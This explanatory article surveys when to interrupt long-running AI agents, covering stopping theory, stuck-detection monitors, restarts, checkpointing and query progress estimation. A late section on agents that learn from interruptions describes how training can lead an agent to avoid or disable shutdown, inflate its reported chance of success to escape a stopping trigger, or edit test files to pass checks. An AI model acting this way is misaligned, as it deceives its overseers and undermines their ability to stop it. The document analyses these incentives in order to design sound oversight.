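# Progress and completion estimates as triggers for interrupting long-running AI agents

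## Long-running agents and the ways to interrupt them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task through a series of actions, reading the result of each before choosing the next, without a person directing every step. Agents fix software, search the web, operate desktop programs and place orders, and a single task can take minutes, hours or days. Someone therefore has to decide when to interrupt them. The simplest method is a fixed limit on steps or spending, but this stops a run that is about to succeed just as it stops one that is making no progress. An estimate of how close the agent is to finishing, or how likely it is to finish at all, could in principle do better. Researchers have tested many such estimates, mostly on coding agents, because software comes with tests that show whether the work is correct.

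### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a website lets visitors log in with an empty password, an example adapted from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A developer gives a coding agent the bug report and a copy of the code. The software around the model, called the *harness*, builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the bug report. The model processes the prompt as *tokens*, the word fragments that language models take in and produce. Companies usually charge for language models by the token. The model outputs either a closing message or a request to use a tool, for instance to open the file that handles logins. The harness runs the tool and adds its output to the prompt, and the model processes the whole prompt again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it repeats until the model writes a message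 to the user instead of requesting another tool.

One pass through the cycle is a *step*. A *run* is one attempt at the task, from the bug report to the closing message or to whatever stops it earlier. Researchers also call it an attempt, a trial or a trajectory. The part of a run that has already happened is its *prefix*, which is all the information anyone has when deciding whether to interrupt. The model cannot access files directly, and according to teaching slides from UT Austin, nothing on disk changes until the harness runs the tool. This makes the harness a natural place to interrupt a run.

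After the run, a *verifier* checks the work. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the verifier runs the project's tests. A fix passes only if the tests that used to fail now pass and those that already passed still do. The agent's closing message does not affect the result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

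Long runs are expensive partly because the model rereads the history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 100,000 tokens at step 100 and about five million over a 100-step run. The first fifty steps account for only a quarter of that total, so stopping halfway avoids about three quarters of the reading. Harnesses reduce this growth by reusing earlier computation, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) still found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that input tokens make up most of the cost of coding agents.

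### Four quantities that come apart

"How is it going?" can mean at least four things, and an agent can do well on one while doing badly on another.

*Progress* is the share of the task that is done. For code, this is usually the share of required tests that pass. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gives an example in which a patch that makes seven of ten failing tests pass scores 0.70, though the task remains unsolved.

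Suppose the login agent gets further. It adds a check to the website's login form, and nine of ten tests pass. The tenth test logs in through the mobile app, which bypasses the form. The run is 90% done, but it will fail because the agent keeps editing the form. This example is realistic. *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on FeatureBench, a benchmark that requires agents to add whole features to existing software. The agent passed 41.1% of the required tests on average but completed only 23 of 200 tasks. Tasks in *FeatureBench* (2026) have about 63 required tests each, compared with 9 in SWE-bench, so there are many ways for an agent to pass most of the tests without completing the task.

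*Remaining cost* is what the run will still use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the total at the end minus the total so far, and separates the agent's own tokens from the resources its actions commit, such as money, weeks or warehouse space. A low remaining cost doesn't show that a run is going well, since a failing agent may be two steps from claiming success. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on the same problems and found that higher cost did not reliably bring higher accuracy, which tended to peak at intermediate cost. Runs on one task could differ thirtyfold in tokens, though the most expensive of the four typically cost about twice as much as the least expensive.

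The *probability of success* is the chance that the verifier will accept the result if nobody intervenes. Intervention matters here because one sentence from the developer about the mobile app might be enough for the login run to succeed. The definition also separates a forecast of failure from a budget limit. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a very expensive run that eventually passes as a success in its training data.

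An agent is *stuck* when it keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. Working definitions rely on signs that can be checked mechanically. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent as repeating itself when it makes the same tool call with identical arguments for three or more turns in a row, which happened in 12.4% of one model's samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds looser signs, such as a progress measure that has not changed for some number of steps, but warns that "Stagnation is not failure", since agents can get unstuck.

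Long-running agents can also fail without getting stuck. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stalls with "silent semantic drift", in which an agent opens the wrong page or changes the wrong setting, then takes a series of sensible-looking steps toward the wrong result. A loop detector would miss such a run because it contains no loop.

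Four moments in the login example show how the quantities separate:

| Moment | Progress | Remaining cost | Probability of success | Stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is reading files and has edited nothing | 0% | High | Good | No |
| Nine tests pass; the agent rewrites the form again and again | 90% | High | Near zero | Yes |
| Nine tests pass; the agent is writing its closing summary | 90% | Very low | Near zero | No |
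| Nine tests pass; the agent has just opened the mobile login code | 90% | Low | Good | No |

The first row is normal early in a run. In the main collection of runs analysed in *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), only about a third of those still active at 20,000 tokens had made a detectable edit to the code. A rule that penalised zero progress at that point would affect most of them.

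### From a nudge to a halt

Agents continue by default, but continuing is also a decision because every further step uses resources. The mildest alternative is to send a message. The harness may notify a person, ask them a question and wait, or address the agent itself. In one run that Lewis traces, the harness detected at turn 32 that the model had repeated an earlier tool call without having changed any source code, and inserted a reminder to stop repeating and try another approach. An unnecessary message to the agent uses a few dozen tokens, while one to a person takes up their attention, and people who receive many such messages stop reading them.

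A *checkpoint* is a saved state of the work that a later run can return to. Saving one takes few resources and carries little risk when the work is code. But restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the agent has done outside its own files, such as sending an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines a rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus compensating actions, where they exist, for whatever has already taken effect.

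A restart ends the current run and begins the task again in a new one. In a *cold restart*, the new run inherits nothing. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, stopping at 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget leaves the new run 55,000, and it has to explore the code again. The new run can also inherit part of the old one. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers it the old run's edits, labelled as unverified, to apply or ignore. A related option is to hand the task to another model. In the system of Wei and colleagues, a small, cheap model works by default, and a larger one takes over with the recent history when a monitor signals that the small one is stuck.

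Halting ends the run with no replacement. It saves the most when the run was hopeless and loses the most when it was not.

### Two reasons to interrupt

One reason to interrupt a long-running agent is to avoid waste, since a run that is going to fail uses tokens, time and electricity that could go to another task. The other is to prevent harm, such as a deleted database, a leaked password or a payment to the wrong account. A rule that reduces waste can be useless for preventing harm, and vice versa.

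Nearness to completion is a poor indicator of danger. The login agent, for example, could run its tests against the live customer database and wipe it. Progress may be rising and the success estimate high right up to that command, in which case a trigger designed to catch failing runs would not interrupt the run. Many failing runs also pose no danger to anyone.

Saving money and preventing harm also call for different tolerances. An operator who wants to save money can judge a rule by its average savings over a thousand runs, accept that some hopeless runs will continue to the end at full cost, and check only every few steps. A rule meant to prevent harm has to trigger before a destructive action, and it can justify many more false alarms because even one such action may be irreparable.

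Once the model produces no more tokens, the waste ends, but the effects of the agent's actions may continue. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, examines the points at which an operator can cut off an agent, down to the power supply, and finds that none of them undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. According to *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls in common agent software, the recipient of a cancellation under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A halt can itself do damage if it leaves a database half converted. The European Union's AI Act asks for a stop that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state", and *The Law of Stop* argues that whether an agent has reached one depends on where the operator cut it off and what the operator preserved.

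Guidance focused on harm therefore calls for more than a way to stop the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing the effects of those actions where necessary. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds a way to resume safely after an unwarranted interruption, which would make false alarms less disruptive for both purposes.

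### How to score a trigger

A *monitor* is a program or model, separate from the agent, that reads the prefix and produces an estimate. A *trigger* is the rule that determines when the estimate leads to an interruption. The rule is usually a threshold. For example, a trigger might stop the run when the estimated probability of failure passes 80%.

Such a rule can stop a run that would have succeeded, which is a *false stop*, or miss one that would fail. The false-stop rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of would-be successes that the rule stops. *Failure capture*, also called recall, is the share of would-be failures that it stops. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Nobody learns how a halted run would have ended, so researchers mostly test the rule on recorded runs whose outcomes they know.

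Intuition about false stops can be badly wrong. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a rule for ending long runs that its developers switched off after finding in their records that tasks going past 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

Repeated checking increases the risk of stopping a successful run, because a single crossing of the threshold ends the run. If the checks were independent, a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check would stop about 18% of successful runs over twenty checks. Liang and colleagues account for this by basing their threshold on the highest score that each successful run reaches.

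*AUC* ("area under the curve") measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A monitor can get a high AUC just by recognising hard tasks, so Srinivasan and colleagues also compute a *within-task AUC*, which compares failing and successful runs only within the same task. For example, a task with two successes and three failures contributes six pairs.

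A monitor is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often runs succeed. For example, about 70% of the runs it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. Calibration is separate from ranking. If 70% of all runs succeed, a monitor that always outputs 70% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Another monitor could score every failing run below every successful one, for an AUC of 1, but give only scores between 1% and 2%, so a threshold of 50% would stop every run.

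None of these measures reveals how many of the stopped runs deserved it, because that depends on how many runs were going to fail in the first place. Take a trigger with 50% failure capture and a 5% false-stop rate, and apply it to 1,000 runs:

| Runs that would fail | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Share of stops that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| 50 | 25 | about 48 | 34% |

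Both rows use the same trigger, but with the more reliable agent, most of the work it stops is good. Results from Wang, Lyu and colleagues show a milder version of this *base-rate effect*. They set their monitor to a 5% false-stop target on several agents, and about 88% of its stops were correct for an agent that failed roughly half its tasks, compared with 76% for one that failed a third.

Whether the trigger saves money depends on how often runs fail. Liang and colleagues derive that, for a policy that halts runs without replacing them, the cost per success falls only if the share of total running cost that the stops avoid is greater than the false-stop rate plus the monitor's own cost as a share of that total. Suppose that every run costs the same, each stop comes halfway through the run's spending, and monitoring is free. When 300 runs would fail, the 185 stops avoid 9.25% of the total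 cost, which exceeds the 5% false-stop rate, and each success becomes about 4.5% cheaper. When only 50 would fail, the stops avoid about 3.6%, and each success becomes about 1.4% more expensive than it would be without interruptions.

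## Stopping, restarting and saving in mathematical theory

Averages over many runs show whether a trigger saves more money than it costs, but the operator of a single run has to decide what to do with that run after part of the money has been spent. Statisticians and computer scientists studied such decisions long before language-model agents existed, for factory inspection, mainframe jobs and search algorithms. They found exact rules, but each rests on assumptions, and several of those assumptions don't hold for agents. Some rules still work better than others when their assumptions fail.

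### Paying for one more step

Suppose a bug fix is worth $20, the agent has a 15% chance of producing it, and $4 of work remains. Finishing the run would return $3 on average and cost $4, so the operator should stop. If only $1 of work remained, finishing would gain $2 on average after costs, so the operator should continue.

Money already spent on the run, whether $2 or $200, lowers the value of stopping and continuing equally, because the operator can't get it back either way. It matters to the decision only as evidence. If runs that reach $200 rarely succeed, then 15% was the wrong number to use.

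Now suppose that the first $1 of the remaining $4 pays for a test that reveals whether the run will succeed. In the 15% of cases where it will, the operator spends the other $3 and collects $20, and otherwise the operator stops. This plan is worth 0.15 × ($20 − $3) − $1 = $1.55 on average, so the run is worth continuing as far as the test, even though committing the full $4 without a test would not be worthwhile. An imperfect test that passes every good run is still worth its cost if it catches at least about 40% of the bad ones.

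*Optimal stopping* theory handles any number of such decision points with a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

value now = the larger of (value of stopping) and (average value after the next step − cost of that step)

The value after the next step has the same definition, so the calculation starts at the last possible step and works backwards.

Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, used this recursion to turn a progress measure into a trigger. Their rule's two inputs are the time steps left before the deadline and the units of work left. In their example, each step carries a penalty of 1 and completes a unit of work with probability 0.5, and finishing on time earns a reward of 100.

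A task with five units left and five steps to do them in has a 1 in 32 chance of success, about 3%, and committing to all five steps would lose 1.9 on average. But the operator can stop after the first step that completes nothing, since the deadline is then out of reach. This option cuts the expected spending from 5 to 1.9 and makes the task worth 1.2, so the operator should continue. With six units and six steps, the operator should give up. A trigger that stopped every run with less than a 10% chance of success would stop the five-unit task too, because it ignores how soon, and after how little spending, the operator would learn that the run will miss its deadline.

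*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning machine-learning models, splits the value of continuing into the net gain from the next step and an *option value*, which is the value of being able to choose again after seeing that step's result. Because the option value is never negative, a rule that considers only the next step's gain can stop too early but never too late. *Learning When to Think* (2026) likewise concludes that when a model decides how long to compute before acting, what matters is the value of the best continuation, however many steps away it is.

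Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, prove that deciding whether to stop by looking only one step ahead is optimal if, once a step is not worth taking, no later step will be. They also point to an inference algorithm that fails this condition because its expected improvement is flat at first and substantial later. Coding agents often behave like that algorithm. They read for a long time before their first edit, and even after that the number of passing tests may not change until they make the last necessary edit, so a one-step rule would stop many of them too early.

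The same calculation can include asking a person for help if their time is given a dollar value. Suppose a question costs $3 of a developer's time and the answer raises the agent's chance of success from 15% to 60%. Asking at once is worth 0.6 × $20 − $4 − $3 = $5, well above the $1.55 from testing alone. Testing first and asking only if the test fails is worth $5.45, because the developer isn't interrupted when the agent needs no help. This assumes the developer can help just as much after a failed test. If a question costs more than about $7.60, the operator should test and never ask.

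Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for a related decision, in which a small model can hand its task to a larger one. Under a simple comparison between handing over now and finishing alone, the small model should hand over when its own probability of success falls below

larger model's success probability − (handover cost ÷ error cost) + (small model's remaining cost ÷ error cost)

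If the larger model succeeds 80% of the time, a handover costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $20, the threshold is 0.90 with $4 of work left and 0.75 with $1 left. Handing over early can therefore save money even when the current model is doing fairly well. Shaikh notes that the formula leaves out option value and gives a Bellman recursion that includes it.

All of these rules assume the success estimate is correct. In the $20 example, running to the end is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20%, so if a monitor outputs 25% when the true chance is 15%, the agent keeps running when it should stop. Shaikh proves that the estimate's miscalibration bounds the extra cost of relying on it, and identifies confidently wrong estimates as the main danger.

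The estimates have to come from past runs, and stopping runs distorts that record. Hansen and Cohen point out that a rule learned from experience is based only on the outcomes of runs it lets continue. If the rule starts out too strict, it stays too strict, because it stops runs that would have succeeded before their outcomes can be recorded. Their remedy is to let some runs, chosen at random, continue past the point where the rule would stop them. This adds only modest waste when an operator uses the rule to save resources, but it is much harder to justify when the rule exists to prevent harm.

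### Detecting a stuck agent from weak signals

A single step without progress is weak evidence that an agent is stuck. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, combines many weak signals and stops as soon as the combined evidence is strong enough. Suppose that a step brings no progress with probability 0.9 if the agent is stuck and 0.6 if it is not. A step without progress is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the agent is stuck as if it is not. A step with progress is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 times as likely, so it offsets between three and four steps without progress.

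The test multiplies the factors together, updating the product after each step, and compares it with two thresholds. If α and β are the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses, the upper threshold is (1 − β) ÷ α and the lower one is β ÷ (1 − α). With both rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. If the first seven steps show no progress, the product is 17.1. An eighth raises it to 25.6, and the test classifies the agent as stuck. If the first three steps all show progress, the product falls below 1/19 and the test classifies the agent as not stuck. A stuck agent still makes occasional progress in this example, so the test takes about 12 steps on average to detect one.

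Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates as the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. Their result requires the observations to be independent once one knows which hypothesis is true. That is plausible for items from a production line, and it can be a reasonable approximation when a program buys separate answers to a yes-or-no question from language models, as in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), which uses the same pair of boundaries. But an agent's steps depend on one another. When a healthy agent decides to read eight files, it makes one decision, so the right factor for those eight steps is much closer to 1.5 than to 1.5⁸, or 25.6. Multiplying as if the steps were independent would wrongly mark the agent as unhealthy.

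Wald's test also assumes that an agent is either stuck from the start or never stuck, whereas long runs often go well for a while and then stall. After 40 normal steps in the example, the running product would favor "not stuck" so strongly that reversing it would take nearly 70 more steps. E. S. Page's *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), published in 1954, avoids this by adding up the logarithms of the factors and resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, so earlier progress does not count in the agent's favor. With the same upper threshold, CUSUM takes roughly 13 steps to detect an agent that has just become stuck.

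The drawback is that CUSUM never clears an agent for good, so any healthy run that goes on long enough will set off a false alarm. A threshold of 19 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 19 steps apart on average. To guarantee 1,000 steps, the operator has to raise the threshold to 1,000, and detection then takes about 30 steps. An operator who pays by the token may accept 30 wasted steps in a run of several hundred, but that delay is too long to stop an agent that is about to delete a database.

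Dubey (2026) tested CUSUM on agents in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, tool use and timing, then accumulates its prediction errors. It caught between 48% and 100% of deliberately induced loops, depending on the dataset. But when Dubey calibrated it on one language model and applied it to another doing matched tasks, the AUC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUC to 0.885. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 in the example above would presumably also need recalibrating for each new agent.

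Dubey also found that many failing runs end too soon for evidence to build up. In a collection of runs from another research group, 61% of failing runs were over within three steps of going wrong. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor detected only 4.8% of the failures. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests dealing with the dependence between steps by looking for a change in how each observation relates to what came before it. An operator then needs a model of normal behaviour that accounts for the run's history.

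*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids the independence assumption in a different way. It uses the scores that an existing monitor gives an agent after each step. For each step number, it trains a classifier on all the scores up to that step from past runs with known outcomes. It then converts the classifier's output into a ratio that measures how much more likely the whole sequence of scores so far is among failing runs than among successful ones. Because the ratio is for the whole sequence, the scores don't need to be independent of each other.

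If the ratio is exact, the probability that it ever reaches 1 ÷ α during a successful run is at most α, no matter how many times the monitor checks. When α is 5%, the threshold is 20, almost the same as Wald's 19.

In practice the ratio is only an estimate, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from the highest value that each successful calibration run reached. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) observes that this weakens the guarantee, which now holds with high probability over the choice of calibration runs. At Sadhuka and colleagues' settings, a 5% target requires at least 116 successful calibration runs; with fewer, the method never stops a run. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, so changing the model or the mix of tasks voids it.

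E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and question-answering problems. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the allowed false-stop rate was 40%. E-valuator stopped 31% of successful runs, compared with 60% when a threshold was applied to the monitor's raw scores, and it still caught 78% of the failures. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping early kept 86% of the original accuracy with 84% of the tokens, or about 2% fewer tokens per success, not counting the monitor's own computation. The runs were short. In one comparison, the method rejected failing attempts after an average of 5.5 steps. It remains unknown whether a few hundred calibration runs would be enough for agents that take hundreds of steps.

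### What elapsed time reveals

How to estimate an agent's remaining time from its elapsed time depends on how run lengths vary. If nearly all runs take between 60 and 70 minutes, an agent that has worked for an hour is almost done. If the chance of finishing is the same in every minute, the elapsed time doesn't help predict the remaining time. When run lengths are *heavy-tailed*, with many short runs and a few extremely long ones, the expected remaining time can grow as the run goes on.

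In an extreme case, half of all attempts finish in 10 minutes and half take 1,000, for an average of 505 minutes. An attempt still running after 10 minutes will need another 990. An operator who restarts every attempt that hasn't finished in 10 minutes needs two attempts on average, or 20 minutes in total. In general, the average total time is the average time spent per attempt divided by the chance that an attempt finishes by the cutoff. The cutoff has to be precise, because a cutoff of 100 minutes raises the average total to 110 minutes, and with a cutoff of 9 minutes no attempt ever finishes.

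Operators rarely know the distribution that well. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) devised a schedule that works without knowing it. The attempts last

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

units of time, so that two attempts of any given length precede one of twice that length. They proved that the expected total time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor, and that no schedule chosen without knowledge of the distribution can do substantially better. The choice of unit still makes a practical difference. In the example, a unit of 10 minutes gives an average of about 22 minutes, while a unit of one minute gives about 138, because the schedule goes through 30 attempts that are too short before it reaches a long enough one. Even so, 138 minutes is much better than 505. An operator with records from many tasks can do better than a universal schedule,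 and *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* gives methods for learning a single schedule from such records when run lengths differ between tasks.

All of this requires attempts to be independent, so that a restart is a fresh draw from the distribution. Suppose instead that half of the tasks take 10 minutes on every attempt and the other half take 1,000. A log of run lengths pooled across tasks would look the same as before, but an operator who stopped every attempt at 10 minutes would now finish only the easy tasks, however often they restarted the hard ones. Language-model agents fall between these two cases. Random sampling makes their attempts differ, but each attempt uses the same model, with the same weaknesses, on the same code, and attempts at one task do tend to have the same outcome.

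Restart theory was developed for algorithms that are always right when they finish, but an agent can finish with a wrong fix. If a verifier checks the result immediately, the operator can treat a wrong fix as an unfinished attempt. Without a verifier, a short cutoff favours whatever the agent can produce quickly, including false claims of success.

An operator who already has a usable result may consider another attempt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this choice as a *Pandora's box* problem, in which each box costs money to open and holds a random reward that can still be claimed later. For repeated attempts by the same model, the solution is to stop once the best result so far reaches a single cutoff, the value at which the expected improvement from one more attempt equals its cost. If an attempt costs $2 and has a 15% chance of producing a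 $20 fix, the cutoff is $6.67. An operator with a partial patch worth $8 should keep it, since another attempt would add only $1.80 on average. If the patch is worth $5, another attempt is worth buying because it would add $2.25 on average.

### How often to save and inspect

A checkpoint limits how much work a failure can destroy, but making one takes time. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out the balance for jobs on mainframe computers:

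best interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

The formula balances the time spent saving against the work lost to failures. Longer intervals mean fewer saves but more work lost per failure, since a failure comes halfway through an interval on average. Total overhead is lowest when the two losses are equal. At the installation Young described, an IBM 360/50, saving took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart, which gives an interval of 21 minutes. For a coding agent that needs 5 seconds to save its files and history and fails every two hours, the formula gives about four and a half minutes. These inputs don't need to be exact, because an interval twice or half the ideal length raises the overhead by only 25%.

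Engineers have used Young's formula for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). The formula includes only the part of saving time that holds up the work, so an agent that saves in the background can save often. Teams of agents may need to save more often than the formula indicates. Benoit, Perotin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Checkpointing Workflows à la Young/Daly Is Not Good Enough* that the risk of a severe delay to at least one task grows with the number of tasks running side by side.

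Young's model assumes that failures occur at random, at a constant average rate. Young acknowledged that real failures cluster, because people often believe they have fixed the cause when they have not. Agents that repeat a mistaken repair fit this pattern well.

The more serious problem is that the operator in the model notices a failure the moment it happens. A crashed mainframe job is obvious, but an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working and saving checkpoints. If the agent saves a checkpoint every 10 steps and CUSUM takes 30 steps to raise an alarm, roughly the last three checkpoints contain the mistake. The operator has to keep older checkpoints and work out which of them predates the mistake.

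Inspections involve a similar trade-off when they cost money, as when a larger model reads the history or a person reviews the code. Suppose an agent gets stuck once per $10 of spending on average, and a check that reliably detects this costs 5 cents. A stuck agent wastes half an interval of spending on average before the next check, so Young's formula applies with money in place of time. The best interval is √(2 × $0.05 × $10) = $1 of spending, and checks and waste then each add about 5% to the bill.

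Hansen and Zilberstein developed a more flexible schedule for *anytime algorithms*, programs that an operator can stop at any time to get an answer that improves the longer they run, such as a route planner that gradually shortens its route. They use earlier runs to build a table of how likely an answer of a given quality is to reach each quality level after a given amount of further time. A Bellman recursion then determines, for each combination of quality and elapsed time, how much longer to run and whether to inspect the answer then or stop without looking. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision, so the schedule delays it when the algorithm is improving quickly and almost any result would lead the operator to continue.

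Hansen and Zilberstein's proof of optimality assumes that future improvement depends only on the current quality of the answer. That assumption fails for the login agent, whose nine passing tests could mean either an almost finished fix or a dead end. Hansen and Zilberstein also acknowledge that it may be impossible to observe an answer's quality while the program runs, because measuring it can require knowing the best possible answer.

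Agents can also make their work worse, which an anytime algorithm by definition does not. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) applies optimal stopping to a model that repeatedly rewrites code to improve it. The method avoids this problem by keeping the best-scoring version so far and basing the stopping decision on that version's score. This works as long as an automatic score can identify the best version and the rejected versions have had no effects outside the workspace.

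### When the agent learns from interruptions

The analysis so far applies to an agent that, like a mainframe job, does not react to the rule that might stop it. But developers train agents by *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more frequent when it earns more reward, and interruptions during training affect that reward.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. Nobody intended to discourage outdoor work, but the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task. A robot that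 could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

An agent is *safely interruptible* under their definition if interruptions during training have no lasting effect on what it learns. In the limit, it acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions rather than an event in its environment. They also start the probability of an override below 1 and raise it towards 1 over time, so that the agent can still explore the situations in which people interrupt it.

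Whether this succeeds depends on the learning algorithm. *Q-learning* estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. An override that forces a different action doesn't affect this estimate, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. *Sarsa*, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions affect its estimates and the agent learns to avoid places where it gets interrupted.

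They demonstrate the difference with a two-state environment. Alternating between the states earns 1 per step, but in the second state an override can force an action that earns 0. Staying put in the first state earns 0.9 and never leads to an interruption. With future rewards discounted by half at each step, alternating is worth 2 if nobody interrupts and at most 1.75 if overrides occur at least half the time, while staying put is worth 1.8. With overrides that frequent, Sarsa learns to stay put. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When an override occurs, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

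These proofs require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that never stops exploring. An agent that has emailed a customer or deleted a database can't return to the earlier state, and no one could reasonably let it explore every possibility. The results also apply only in the limit of learning, so they don't guarantee how an agent behaves before then. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but no computer could run that agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the idea to groups of agents that learn together.

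Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model directly towards the actions that earned reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple modification sometimes helps. After training, a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so an interruption does not change them. But the model can still read about the stopping rule in its instructions and take it into account when it plans, and no theorem about learning updates covers that.

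The incentive is strongest when the trigger depends on what the agent reports. Suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other, and that the harness stops every run in which the agent puts its chance of success below 30%. An agent whose true chance is 15% gets no reward if it reports 15%, because the harness stops it. If it reports 30%, it continues and gets an average reward of 0.15. The same holds for any true chance between zero and 30%, so training favours inflated reports in the runs the trigger was meant to stop. Progress reports have the same weakness if an agent gets more time for reporting "80% done" than "20% done". If an agent gets help from a person or a stronger model when it reports being stuck, the incentive can reverse, and the agent may gain by giving up early.

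This requires no intention to deceive. Training only has to sample some inflated reports and reward them more than honest ones.

Discarding the halted runs from the training data does not solve the problem, because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own. In the example, the discarded runs would be the ones with low, honest reports, and the model would train only on runs in which it had reported at least 30%. Penalising inaccurate forecasts is more promising, but a halted run has no final outcome to score its forecast against. The developers would have to let a random share of the runs due to be halted finish, much as Hansen and Cohen recommend for rules that are too strict.

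Another approach is to base the trigger on something other than the agent's own report, such as tests that the harness runs itself. The agent then gains nothing from a false report. It can still gain by changing what the tests measure, for instance by editing the test files, so the harness has to prevent the agent from changing those files.

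## Measuring how much of a task is done

To measure progress without relying on the agent's reports, a harness needs something to count and an estimate of the final count. Researchers have studied this problem longest for database queries and robots, where they can check afterwards how much of the work was done at each moment.

### Progress bars for database queries

*Estimating Progress of Execution for SQL Queries*, by Chaudhuri, Narasayya and Ramamurthy, develops progress estimates partly to help people decide whether to let a long-running database query finish. A database executes a query as a tree of operations, each of which requests rows one at a time from the operations below it. Progress is the number of requests so far divided by the total the whole query will make. Nobody knows that total until the query ends, so the simplest estimator uses the share of input rows that the query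 has read.

Chaudhuri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy (2005), in *When Can We Trust Progress Estimators for SQL Queries?*, prove that progress estimates for database queries can be badly wrong. In round numbers, their example is a query that reads 1,000 customers and looks up the orders of selected ones in a table of 10,000 orders. After 900 customers it has found no orders. If the remaining customers have none either, the query is 90% done. If one of them has 9,000 orders, it is 9% done. The rows read so far are the same in both cases, and the database's summary statistics can be too. So no estimator can guarantee to tell whether a query is more or less than half done, even if errors are ignored when the true figure is between 10% and 90%.

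Estimates work when the rows read so far are representative of the rest. If rows arrive in random order, the simple estimator is right on average. Another estimator assumes the query will do the least work still possible. It never understates progress, and it overstates progress by at most a factor of the average number of requests per input row. That factor was below 1.25 for 14 of 21 benchmark queries.

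A more cautious estimator divides the work so far by the geometric mean of the smallest and largest possible totals, and no estimator has a better worst case. In a test where the row requiring the most work came last, its largest error was 25 percentage points, compared with nearly 50 for the other two. But when no row required much work, it was off by 20% even at the end, while the simple estimator was almost exact. Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably determine during a query which estimator to trust, because the answer can depend on a row that the query hasn't read yet.

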